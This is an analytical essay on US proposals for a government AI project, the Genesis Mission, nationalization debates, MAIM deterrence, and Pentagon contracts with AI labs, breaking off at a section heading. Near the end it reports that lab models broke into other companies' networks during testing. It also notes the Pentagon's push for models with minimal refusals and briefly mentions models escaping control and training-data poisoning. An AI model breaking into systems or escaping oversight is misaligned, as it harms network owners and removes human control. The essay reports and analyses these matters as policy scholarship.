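Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings under a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders before others. A manufacturer of chips or electrical transformers could have to fill the AI programme's orders before those of a hospital or carmaker that had ordered first. The rating comes closer than anything else in the recommendation to what securitization theory calls an extraordinary measure, because it suspends companies' usual freedom to choose their customers.

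The recommendation leaves open who would own the resulting system and how secret the work would be. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan and Apollo projects also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, the government owned the plutonium that its contractors made.

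The commission presented little evidence about China. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the full report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend the American programme. The report documents China's wish to lead the AI industry, which is a different aim from building AGI. American officials and politicians similarly went beyond their evidence in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

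Kuiken, who proposed the programme to his colleagues, told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce it. This argument needs less evidence, and it is a fair reason to watch China closely and to fund research as insurance. It is a weaker reason to race, because no discovery about China could count against it.

Axios also asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His reply doesn't address loss of control, because neither government would then be in charge of the system.

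### The Genesis Mission

A year later, President Trump launched a quite different project under a similar label. His order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The accompanying press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), instead cites the Apollo programme as the inspiration.

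The order, which does not mention AGI, requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific datasets in a single platform, train AI models for particular sciences on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

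The projects are what one would expect from a science agency. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear power facilities faster and run them more cheaply. By October officials had adopted Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and they promised discoveries made with it in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The twelve projects in that round, worth $159 million in total, include a simulation of a fusion device, a method for designing enzymes and software for running particle accelerators.

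Genesis also has far less funding than the Manhattan Project had. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several agencies are contributing. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP a year, or about $100 billion today, according to an estimate by Aschenbrenner in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The total for Genesis is about a twentieth of that annual figure. The same article puts the private investment committed to Stargate, a data centre venture centred in Texas, at roughly $100 billion a year, so companies had already committed money at the Manhattan Project's peak rate without a government programme.

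Trump also made the order subject to available appropriations, so it provided no funding itself. A year after the launch, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, was disputing reports that his office had diverted other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project in some ways. The Energy Department and its laboratories descend from the bomb project, several of those laboratories still work on nuclear weapons, and the order requires vetting of users and protection of classified data. The order also uses the language of wartime emergency, describing a race for "global technology dominance", though it names no rival. But the research programme follows ordinary procedures. The department announces the winners by name, 342 institutions took part in the first round, and agencies must stay within existing law and budgets.

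### Calls for public ownership in 2026

By 2026 the public argument was more about taking control of existing labs than starting a government one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes hard nationalization, in which the state seizes a company, from soft nationalization, in which the company stays private but the state gains a say over who may use its models and when it may release them. The essay predicts that Washington would start with reports and tests, then set conditions on training and release, and then draw the labs into classified work. The government would seize a lab only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous model that officials learned about too late.

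The essay concludes that soft nationalization is already under way, but the term is too broad. Drug companies report their trial results to a regulator and need its permission to sell, and nobody calls them partly nationalized. State access to a lab's models resembles ownership only when officials can also direct what the lab builds.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included hard nationalization among the options in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced in September of that year. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a new evaluation programme in the Energy Department would propose forms of oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for use if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

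Other proposals have little to do with defence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the AI companies through a wealth fund, which would spread their profits and give the public a vote in their decisions. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he favoured public equity, but less than 50%. Trump, whose administration had taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, spoke in June of "a partnership with the American public".

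*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) goes further and proposes nationalizing the companies, but only if they fail financially. Their research divisions would become national laboratories under congressional oversight, and their data centres would be run like water or power utilities. The new labs would publish their work and stop pursuing AGI. Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, want the option to nationalize in case AI succeeds too well.

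Security language can also serve the political left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the American "oligarchs" who own the labs must not hold it. Most American securitizing moves present China as the enemy instead.

The industry has taken the possibility seriously. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other technology executives for six months "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). Altman had called it not "super likely on the current trajectory" (Futurism). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, dismissed Senator Sanders' proposal for government equity as a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026). In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam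 Thierer objects that every technological revolution brings demands for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth.

Governments control some technologies for good reasons, so Thierer's observation about history does not show that this demand is wrong. The practical objections are harder to answer. The Cairo Review essay lists unsettled questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution. It also argues that even the Chinese government, which has far more power over companies, hesitates to seize its labs for fear of losing the engineers who make them useful. American researchers could leave more easily, and Schneier and Sanders would cut their pay to civil service levels.

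The versions differ enough that support for one says little about support for another.

| Version | Who owns the models | Who pays | Secrecy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Undecided; perhaps a joint venture under state direction | Congress, up to trillions of dollars | Core team at a secure site | Superintelligence before China |
| The commission's programme | Not specified | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Not specified | AGI before China |
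| Genesis Mission | Companies supply general models; the government trains scientific ones | Several agencies, about $5 billion | Public awards, vetted access | Double scientific productivity |
| Senator Sanders's fund | Companies, half owned by the public | The companies, in shares | None added | Shared wealth and decisions |
| Schneier and Sanders's public labs | The government | Taxpayers and users | Open by design | A useful public service |

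### Reasons to centralize

Only the first two versions in the table would put frontier development itself under national security direction. The best argument for doing so is protection against theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, has the model. Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can protect the weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and help from American spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, though it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

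The history of the bomb weakens this argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a lab guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end. Model weights may be easier to guard than ideas, but the government could also guard private data centres and vet private staff without merging the labs.

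A merger would also reduce the number of competitors. An American lab's nearest rival is often another American lab, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with full enmity were less likely to cause a disaster than five. Pooling chips and researchers might also lengthen the lead over China. In the two-team version of the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If a merger doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 while Chinese enmity stayed at 0.4, the safety level would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If the merger also alarmed Beijing enough to double its enmity to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.25.

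The remaining argument for a Manhattan Project for AI is that it could pause development. Aschenbrenner imagines a week in which tests of a new model look ambiguous and the researchers want to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. A single authority could order the delay, giving up part of the national lead, whereas separate companies would have to agree on it while each feared that another would defect.

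Central control makes a pause easier to carry out but does not give anyone a reason to want one, so the project could also refuse. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government would handle such a week competently, but he trusts start-ups less. Much would depend on the project's instructions, and stopping would be awkward for a programme that Congress had "dedicated to racing". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the government has already taken direct control, and still identifies seven safety features that would be needed to reduce the risks.

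### Reasons against

The most serious difficulty is how China would respond. The Cairo Review essay reports that Chinese analysts already treat the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as a sign that American labs serve the state. American analysts often say the same about Chinese labs. A declared crash programme would remove any doubt left in Beijing, which might then start the race that the commission assumed was already in progress.

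Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a deal modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology. In return for giving up their own projects, they would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the United States would not use it offensively against them. They would have to trust that promise for as long as the United States held the advantage.

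In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body's control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is summarized in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, a country that is well ahead in AI may be poorly placed to negotiate limits, whatever it offers.

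A single project would also concentrate power at home. Aschenbrenner responds that private superintelligence could let a company's chief executive overthrow the government. He trusts the armed forces more because courts, laws and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained them for centuries. Yet he adds in a footnote that the executive would not need employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. The restraints on the armed forces work partly because a government needs many people to cooperate, and a president whose orders went to AI systems instead of generals would not need that cooperation either.

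Secrecy makes outside restraint harder still. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice president. Aschenbrenner says that an AI project should not repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm its leading officials. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, found that secrecy can damage both an organization's own deliberations and the trust needed to cooperate with rivals. Outsiders would not know about a worrying test result in a closed project, and its researchers could not easily ask them to check whether the result was real.

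### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people oppose Aschenbrenner's project on security grounds even though they take superintelligence as seriously as he does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, warn that an American Manhattan Project would invite sabotage. A rival that expected permanent subordination, or a disaster if the project went out of control, would have good reason to attack it before it finished.

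They propose a strategy based on this fact. Cold War deterrence rested on mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. Their equivalent for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power watches the other's AI projects. If one tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, the other disables the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to deter both from trying. Hatz describes two further parts of the strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen American competitiveness.

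MAIM appeals to people worried about catastrophe because it gives states a selfish reason for restraint. A government doesn't have to care about humanity's survival to hold back, as long as it expects to be attacked otherwise.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way, because it requires a country to strike first, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons and has not attacked anyone. Under mutual assured destruction, a country deters an attack by promising to retaliate, and does nothing if the other country does nothing. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also covers, use deterrence for the opposite purpose. Threats of retaliation would protect AI infrastructure from attack, so that rival AI powers could coexist. The two arrangements cannot both work fully, because the better a country deters attacks on its data centres, the less it needs to fear sabotage when it races.

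MAIM also needs a threshold for attack that both governments recognize. A missile launch is easy to identify, but a bid for superintelligence might look like the next large training run at a company that has done many. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, while acting on suspicion may start a war over a routine commercial model. Detection is also uncertain, since AI development leaves fewer physical traces than a uranium plant, and satellite images might not reveal an improvement in algorithms at all.

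And sabotage may only delay a project. Wrecking a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge. A government that expected attacks could spread out its computers or bury them, and might feel pressure to work faster between strikes.

Defenders can answer that deterrence needs only enough risk to make a bid for dominance unattractive, not certain detection or complete destruction. Large training runs are still hard to hide because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, and labs with poor security are easy to spy on. But relying on poor security conflicts with the main reason for a government project, which for Aschenbrenner is to keep Chinese intelligence out of the labs. The strategy also calls for securing weights against terrorists and other rogue actors, so labs would have to keep them out while staying visible to a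 superpower. An agreed system of inspections might make that possible, but it would require the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

### What carries over from the bomb

Some features of the bomb project carry over to AI. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, and in both cases researchers foresaw an enormous capability before anyone had built it. Both also depend on physical inputs that only a few suppliers control. Several writers whom Hatz reviews propose governing advanced chips much as treaties govern enriched uranium.

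The two technologies differ, however, in who owned them first. The American government built the first atomic bombs, and civilian nuclear power came later. Companies built frontier AI with private money and sold it to the public before the military took much interest. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how this difference affects who controls the technology's use. An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company alone can decide to release a model, but any harm from the release comes later, when some users turn the model to malicious ends. Gibbons thinks the analogy helps to the extent that it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

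Frontier AI models are released to the public, whereas the Manhattan Project could keep its weapons in a few guarded places because nobody wanted to sell them to hundreds of millions of customers. An AI project could match that secrecy only by giving up the commercial use that now funds frontier models, or by keeping separate models for the state and the public.

The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew what success would look like, and the July 1945 test in New Mexico showed that they had achieved it. AI capability improves gradually, and the commission contradicted itself when it defined its target. A project without a clear endpoint is hard to fund as a crash programme and even harder to declare complete, so its emergency powers could last indefinitely.

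Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison. The Cairo Review essay quotes him saying that he recommends Nvidia's chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". He profits from selling those chips abroad, and a technology with harmless uses can also have catastrophic ones. The essay warns that the comparison may be self-fulfilling. When American executives liken AI to nuclear weapons, officials in Beijing may take it as a statement of Washington's intentions.

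Hatz accepts most of the differences but still defends the comparison, because much of the research does not depend on close similarity. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The early nuclear years also show that governments will sometimes consider proposals that would normally look naive, such as handing their most powerful weapon to an international body.

The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, with those scientists having little say over how it was used.

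## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs require?

In the summer of 2025, four of the leading American AI labs agreed to build prototypes for the military. Two of them had once ruled out much of this work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

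OpenAI kept some limits. The American Bazaar's *DOD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025) noted that OpenAI's usage policy still barred customers from using its services to develop or use weapons, and OpenAI said the military's uses would have to follow the policy. But companies can change their own usage policies, as both companies had just done.

In securitization theory, the labs' executives are one of the audiences whose consent the military needs, and the policy changes suggest that the military was getting it. The changes don't prove that the executives accepted a claim about national survival, because they could also have wanted the business of a customer with a budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

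### A ceiling of $200 million

The Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025) made its first award to OpenAI in June 2025. On 14 July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. It also wanted access to the labs' engineers and hoped the companies would come to understand national security needs better (CDAO 2025).

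OpenAI and the Department of Defense described the work differently. OpenAI wrote about better health care for service members, simpler access to purchasing data and cyber defence. An official quoted by DefenseScoop said that OpenAI's talent was "critical" for workflows that would "increase Joint Force lethality". The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) covers both kinds of work with the phrase "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work.

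The awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains these as binding agreements to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to ordinary contracts. The Pentagon uses the same kind of agreement for many other technologies, so the exemption does not show that it is securitizing AI by treating it as exceptional.

An agreement's ceiling is the most the government may pay under it, while its obligation is the money the government has legally committed. The July notices for Anthropic and Google list a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998 for each agreement, so the obligation is about 1% of the ceiling. OpenAI's obligation was also just under $2 million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A company called AIQ Phase LLC received what appears to be xAI's award, with the same value and obligation as the Anthropic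 and Google agreements.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public record of OpenAI's agreement, still listed about $2.0 million in obligations when last updated on 31 March 2026. By then, the government had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same amount in obligations for Anthropic, but only as of August 2025. These records may leave out classified spending, and neither covers the period after the Pentagon's larger agreements of May 2026.

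### What the labs agreed to do

Most of what the public knows about the terms came out in September 2026, in more than 400 pages that a news site obtained by suing for government records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the obligations, although the government had blacked out much of the text.

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decisions. These prototypes later became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

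The agreements also let the military share benchmark datasets with labs. These are collections of tasks that test how well a model performs in the military's own uses of AI. A lab that normally tests its model on mathematics and programming could find out, for example, how often the model misidentifies a vehicle in a satellite image. The lab could use the results to correct the model's errors or make it better at finding targets, and often one change would do both. The contracts call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in fields that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

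Under the contracts, the military may brief the labs on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the military on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Labs that advise the Pentagon on strategy have an interest in selling it more AI. The Pentagon has the same problem with aircraft makers, but it has decades of experience in judging their claims.

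Engineers and policy experts from the labs also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. Officers could use such an exercise to practice responding to a confident but false warning of an attack from a model.

The contracts require the labs to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of coming models. Of the labs' obligations, this is the closest to the concern about catastrophic risk. The stated reason is that labs can see what developments are coming and can help the military "avoid strategic surprise". Such a surprise could be a model that escapes human control, or just a new hacking technique that catches the Pentagon unprepared. The contract language that The Intercept quotes does not oblige the Pentagon to act on a forecast.

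Later amendments added deliverables, which the government blacked out. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", but only the title is legible. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which might include one.

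Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the labs say they have set, because companies that claim firm red lines on autonomous weapons had signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase is too vague to support the argument, since it also covers driverless supply trucks and programs that patch computers. The embedded engineers are better evidence of how close the relationship has become, because a company whose staff work at a combatant command cannot easily describe itself as a distant seller of software.

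### The dispute over refusals

Frontier models refuse some requests. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, the model declined. A military that wants to use a model for intelligence or targeting will find such refusals a nuisance.

One of the released documents is an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, it defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version labelled P00003 that day.

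OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. It says the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it before anyone signed.

The government changed its story several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told its reporters to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. Finally, a spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI.

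The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. However, a signed page that refers to version P00003 does not prove which text the signatories saw. The spokesman's statement covers only "active" contracts, so an earlier, superseded contract could have contained the phrase, but OpenAI denies that too. Publishing the final version would settle the matter. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in both articles.

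Both sides' accounts agree on one point: the Pentagon wanted the clause. OpenAI itself says that the department proposed it.

It is less clear what the clause would have meant in practice, because the document does not say which refusals should be removed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, takes it to mean "little or no safeguards". On a milder reading, a model could give an analyst studying an enemy's nerve agents answers that a company would rightly withhold from the public, while still refusing other requests. A model that almost never refused could take over soldiers' tasks without having their ability to reject an unlawful order.

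According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. PYMNTS writes that Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful government decisions about how the military uses its system. If these reports are right, the Pentagon could have Gemini's refusals reduced even if the contract doesn't mention refusals.

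### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

Google's concession was part of an amendment that opened classified networks to Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company signed it in late April while some of its researchers were protesting. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a report that Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Turning down a project is a simpler limit than a contract clause restricting use, because the company doesn't have to find out later whether the military complied.

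On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds an eighth, Oracle. Anthropic is not included because it had refused to allow such use without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

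The announcement permits "lawful operational use" and promises to help soldiers make decisions in complex operations, but it does not describe any safeguards. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Warren (2026) complained that Congress had not seen the contracts either, and requested their full text. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, what tests the Pentagon runs to compare different companies' models on the same task, whether it uses AI to select targets, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Warren is in the opposing party and has political reasons to press these basic questions, but if a senator has to ask whether AI helps choose targets, voters are unlikely to know.

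The Pentagon's most widely used AI service, GenAI.mil, handles more ordinary work. The website launched in December 2025 and lets military personnel, civilian staff and contractors use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to log in immediately and make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day". The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Staff use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned travel forms as one use (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

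About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of roughly three million had tried GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. The two figures can't both be right, because everyone who used the service in one week has also tried it. By either figure, more than half of the department has used it.

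Most of this is ordinary adoption of office software. But the same official said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes, where outsiders cannot see how it uses them. At the conference, the main obstacle the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described was a shortage of computing power. "That scares me," he said of the rush to put AI into everything, "mainly because of capacity."

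Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing, and all three GenAI.mil models have clearance for sensitive unclassified data. That clearance covers the systems that store and process the data. Checking whether a model's answers are accurate enough for a particular job takes a different kind of test.

### The charge of safety revisionism

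Khlaaf argues that the AI industry has weakened that kind of test. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call the process "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but loosened its standards, and that they justify this by pointing to a race with China and to speculative existential risks.

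They start with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. In Starr's view, experts estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, and society decides how much harm to tolerate in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought a society becomes less democratic when experts also decide how much harm is tolerable.

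Once a society has set its limit, engineers turn it into a testable requirement. On one common scale, a safety function at the strictest level, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the labs' safety frameworks have no such numbers. The labs promise, for instance, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define one or say how likely it would have to be before they withheld the model.

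| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Meaning at AI labs, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or vital assets in a specific use | Making a model follow human intentions, and keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets an agreed limit on risk in a defined setting | A document that may also set the limit |
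| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond | Prompting a model to produce harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards |

The redefinition of the safety case matters most for military contracts. A lab that sets the limit and writes the argument that its model meets it can choose a limit the model already meets. An officer who sees the familiar term "safety case" may assume the model has passed the usual military process.

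Khlaaf and Myers West also reject general benchmarks as evidence that a model is ready for military use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles does not show that a model can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack, such as planting false material in the public data that labs train them on. A country that rushed to adopt AI to beat China could therefore make itself more vulnerable to China, which is why they call the process a self-fulfilling prophecy in their subtitle.

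The paper appeared in April 2025, three months before the July awards, so it cannot show what the Pentagon accepted under them. Most of its evidence on the labs comes from their public frameworks, and it documents no case of a military tester approving a weapon based on a lab's safety case. Other facts support its argument, though. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* also asked how officials had tested the four companies' models before the awards. An official said the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to say more. Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* also called Biden's rules on AI risk inadequate and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them.

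The argument is weaker where Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss as speculative the concern about what AI systems might do on their own. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. Khlaaf cites those break-ins as a reason not to trust the labs to design safeguards, but they are also a reason to test for autonomous misbehaviour. An engineer listing the ways a targeting tool might fail could easily overlook the possibility that it attacks a network nobody told it to attack. Testing each use separately would also miss dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen. A military that buys frontier models needs both established safety engineering and the newer tests, and the labs' tests are a poor substitute for a limit on civilian deaths.

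### What the military could learn

The best argument for the contracts is that neither the labs nor the military can test the models properly alone. The labs know how they trained their models and where the models tend to fail, but they know much less than the military about what happens in a command post. Shared benchmarks, performance data and exercises could combine their knowledge before a mistake kills people. Anthropic described its award in these terms, promising to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback" and to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

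Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model has to come from both the companies' internal test results and the government's own ability to run tests. He thought it would be "a big deal" if the labs handed over their models' weights, because the government could then examine a model much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. Withholding them protects them from theft, which is also a security concern, but government testers then have to rely on the access the company gives them.

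Khlaaf and Shanahan disagree less than they seem to. She wants independent testers to check the companies' claims, and the information he wants the companies to provide would help those testers. The public parts of the contracts provide for information exchange but not for an independent evaluator who could reject a model. Better information may change little if the officials who receive a lab's risk forecast are also responsible for speeding up adoption.

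Secrecy limits the benefit for everyone else. A failure that appears on a classified network could come from a flaw in the underlying model, which hospitals and banks may also use. The lab could fix the flaw quietly, but outside researchers might never hear of it.

### Money or influence

The labs are very unlikely to have signed for the money committed at the start. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025. At that rate, OpenAI earned the $2 million initially committed under its award in less than two hours, and the full $200 million in about a week. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a smaller agreement with US Cyber Command for training on an AI platform. According to HigherGov, the government immediately committed $3.5 million under that agreement, more than it had committed under the better-known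 award.

Anthropic's pricing also suggests that the company was not seeking immediate income. In August 2025 it offered its Claude models to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the government's purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). Companies often charge little at first to win customers who will later find it hard to switch, and defence spending is large enough to make that sensible. The value of the classified agreements is not public, so military revenue may already be much higher than the early records suggest.

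From the beginning of the relationship, the labs also received briefings on military plans and a chance to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI's statement on the classified agreement, says that the Pentagon will also set up a working group with leaders from the labs and cloud providers. The Pentagon got early knowledge of coming models and help from engineers it could not have hired at government salaries.

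The small sums also limit the government's power to pressure the labs. A company that earns $200 million in a week can afford to lose a contract capped at that amount, so a threat to cancel it would not be enough to make a lab give up its limits on military use. The government would also need to threaten the lab's business with other customers.

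## Can an AI lab set limits on military use?

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every company that works with the military. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin wrote it in August, drawing mostly on facts that neither side contested.

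### Two exceptions

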